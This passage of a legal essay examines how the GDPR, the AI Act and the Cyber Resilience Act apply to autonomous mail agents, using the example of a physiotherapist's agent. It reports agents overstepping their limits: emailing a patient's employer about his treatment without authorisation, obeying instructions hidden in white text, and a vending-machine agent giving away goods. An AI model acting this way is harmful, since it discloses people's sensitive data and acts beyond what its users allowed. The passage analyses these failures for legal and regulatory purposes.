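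This is hard to reconcile with one of the ICO's main findings, that an agent's design affects how the law applies and how people can exercise their rights. Developers make many of those design choices, but their customers have the legal duty to choose well.

Customers can pass some of the pressure on to the makers of agents. A large clinic, for example, can refuse to buy an agent that has no usable log. Reed and colleagues describe how this worked in British finance, where the regulator requires firms to get their IT providers to promise to disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and grant access for audits. Many of these providers now offer special terms for financial firms. Data protection authorities could similarly publish a list of what controllers should demand from the makers of agents.

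The method works only if the supplier wants the contract. Anna pays OpenClaw's developers nothing, so she cannot pressure them by threatening to leave. In version A, where her mailbox is private, she is probably exempt from Article 25 herself. If so, nobody has a duty under the GDPR to give her agent safe default settings.

### Is the law the wrong kind of law?

Because of these difficulties, some scholars doubt whether data protection law suits agents at all. Others think the law only needs to be applied.

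#### The mismatch argument

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), see a "profound and growing mismatch" between autonomous machines and the existing legal framework, for two reasons. First, the distinction between personal and non-personal data, which determines where the law applies, breaks down when an agent uses every kind of context. Second, consent and purpose limitation become obsolete in practice because nobody can determine in advance what an autonomous agent will intend.

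The first reason is weak for a mail agent. Almost everything in a mailbox relates to someone identifiable, so the GDPR applies. If an agent turns neutral facts into information about people, the legal definition of personal data covers those facts too. This could make the law hard to obey, because the same duties would attach to all text, but it does not leave people without protection.

The point about purposes is more serious, but it confuses the agent's plans with the controller's purpose. The GDPR requires the controller to specify what she wants the data for, which Anna can do without predicting the agent's next step. It has never required a tool to have an ascertainable intent. Fenwick and his co-authors could reply that an instruction such as "take care of my practice" is so open that the agent in effect fills in the goal as well. They are right about instructions like that, but such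 a purpose already fails the law's requirement that purposes be specific.

Their argument is strongest against consent, which must be specific and informed to be valid. A patient can understand that an agent will read his message, but nobody can tell him which conclusions it will draw or where it will send them. The ICO also expects explicit consent to be difficult unless people have a real choice, such as a service that works properly without their sensitive data.

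#### Responsibility for every step

The opposing view is that a controller is responsible for whatever its agent does, even if the agent is unpredictable. Reed and colleagues call the GDPR an outcome-based regime because it requires controllers to achieve certain results and, at least in theory, allows no excuses. The ICO and the AEPD take much the same position.

This view gives the person who benefits from the agent a reason to restrict it. Legislators also do not need to define autonomy or to rewrite the law for each new kind of agent.

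Reed and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. They complain that users are held responsible for risks they cannot understand, and they point out that the law's requirement to achieve results is less absolute than it looks. Regulators are more lenient with controllers that have followed guidance and run sensible governance systems, so the real standard is closer to due diligence. A fine also requires fault, so some controllers may not be liable to one.

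Regulators usually study one breach to prevent the next, but an agent's behaviour varies, so they can learn little from a single failure about what it will do in future. If thousands of agents run on a few similar models, they may all make the same bad choice about sharing data. No one is then responsible for the breaches as a whole, because each user is responsible only for their own small one.

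Defenders of strict attribution can reply that most of this is true of human employees too. A company is liable for what its employees do even though it cannot see into their minds. Reed and colleagues suggest judging an agent by whether it performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. That standard works for the unpaid invoice, because a competent secretary would not have described the treatment to an employer. It is less helpful for failures no human would make, such as obeying instructions hidden in white text on a white background or sending the same wrong letter 300 times.

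#### Authorised, proportionate, reversible

On a third view, the controller is responsible, but establishing this leaves too much unresolved. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system at its headquarters, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. It is easy to say who bears such a loss, but that does not establish whether the agent had authority to give away a console, or how anyone could have stopped it.

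The same is true of the email to the employer. Anna is the controller, and the patient can claim compensation from her. But it also matters that she had not authorised the agent to contact employers, and that disclosing the treatment was disproportionate to an unpaid bill. Nor can she undo the disclosure, since the employer will still know about the treatment even if the patient is compensated.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control, which determines what data a system can reach, from action control, which determines, at the moment the system acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Access control alone would not have stopped the email, because Anna's agent was entitled to read the patient's address, the invoice and the old signature. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar practical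 conclusion from EU product law. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, and to enforce the agent's permissions outside the language model.

Supporters of the attribution view can reasonably answer that the GDPR already contains all three tests. Processing must be necessary and proportionate, security measures must prevent unauthorised disclosure, and a DPIA should consider irreversible harm. On this reading, the email was unlawful under familiar data protection rules, and a new theory adds nothing.

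But those tests bind the controller, who applies them when planning the processing and again when defending it, while the agent acts between those two points. No article of the GDPR expressly requires a pause before an irreversible step. The AEPD's rule of 2 comes close to requiring one, but it is only guidance. A general duty to approve each step would go too far, because it would defeat the purpose of the agent.

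The third position is the most convincing for agents like Anna's, as long as it demands more precise rules and not a different kind of law. A binding code could require logs that the agent cannot alter and approval for a short list of irreversible actions. The ICO's recent questions suggest that its code may take this approach. None of the three positions helps the people who write to an exempt private user.

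### Duties for the makers of agents

Two other EU laws bind the developers whom Article 25 leaves out. They add to the GDPR but do not replace it.

| Law | Main addition for agents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency | Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, logs and human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
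| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Secure default settings, security updates and data minimisation in the product itself | 11 December 2027 |

#### The AI Act

Most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues stress that this does not make them high-risk. The strictest duties apply only to certain products and to listed uses such as recruitment. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. Those duties will usually not apply to an agent that sorts a physiotherapist's mail, although it may read far more sensitive material than the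 recruitment agent does.

The transparency rule has a similar limit. A patient who receives a reply from an agent should learn that software wrote it, but the rule does not help a friend whose email the agent only reads. Makers of general-purpose models must also give information to companies that build on those models. Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic and does not cover the risks of a particular use.

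Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act weak on privacy. They are concerned that an agent moves between personal and professional settings, while people share information expecting it to stay in one of them. A patient's remark that ends up in a message to Anna's sister violates that expectation even if every system involved is accurate and secure. The Act also doesn't apply the duties of professional users to private individuals who use AI for personal purposes, and most of its rules don't cover free, open-source systems that are not high-risk.

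#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act may cover the mail agent better, because it regulates software sold in the EU regardless of what the buyer uses it for. From December 2027, manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A product may process only the data necessary for its intended purpose, and users must be able to delete their data from it permanently and easily. These duties resemble those in Article 25 of the GDPR, but they apply to manufacturers. A private user would benefit as much as a clinic, because the duties do not depend on who the user is.

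Under the Act, a company would find it hard to argue that an agent is secure by default if it sends mail without approval, though the Act would not eliminate prompt injection. The standards that will define such terms are still in preparation, so it is too early to know how strict the requirement will be for software that reads strangers' text.

The Act also treats open-source software more leniently. It does not apply to software that its developers supply non-commercially. An organisation that supports an open-source project meant for commercial use can be a "steward", which has lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and cannot be fined. The OpenClaw Foundation could be a steward. A company that packaged and sold the same code would be a manufacturer and would have to change the defaults, but anyone who downloaded the free version would still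 get the settings the volunteers had chosen.
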